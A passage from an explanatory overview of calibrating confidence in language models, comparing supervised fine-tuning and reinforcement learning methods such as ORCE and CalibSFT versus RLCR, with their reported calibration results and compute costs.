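*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced better calibration than reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The paper measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the decision. Fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 0.07 on a test of everyday knowledge and 0.04 on a content moderation test, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar data. Reinforcement learning made the models about 3% more accurate but left them extremely overconfident. When the researchers added calibration to the training objective, ECE fell by up to nine points with no loss of accuracy. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a reward that ignores confidence, which Damani and colleagues also found.

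In the LoVeC experiments on long answers, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave the most orderly probabilities over the confidence scores and supervised fine-tuning gave the least orderly.

*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the order of confidence instead of its exact value. The model settles on its answer first, so training the confidence doesn't directly disturb the answer. The method estimates from several samples how likely each answer is to be right, and the reward favours higher confidence for answers that are more likely to be right. The researchers report better calibration and better prediction of failures on reasoning and knowledge tests, with accuracy largely unchanged. A reward based on order addresses discrimination, where CalibSFT alone fell short. By itself, it couldn't set the level of confidence, because stating 95% and 90% for two answers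 satisfies it as well as stating 70% and 20%.

Sometimes supervised fine-tuning comes first simply to teach the model the output format. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The researchers first tried to teach this format through penalties in the reward, but none of the several weights they tried worked, so they taught it with supervised examples before starting reinforcement learning.

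### What the extra stage costs

Supervised fine-tuning can take more processor time than reinforcement learning for a single run, because making its labels requires sampling many replies. Wang and colleagues report that 200 training steps on the same processors took 8.8 processor-hours for CalibSFT and 127 for RLCR, but sampling 50 replies per question for CalibSFT's labels took another 147. Sampling ten replies per question reduces the 147 hours to about 32, and the smaller experiment with the better AUROC on general questions used ten. A developer can also reuse the same replies to prepare the model for several reinforcement learning methods, while each of those methods has to sample new replies throughout its own training.
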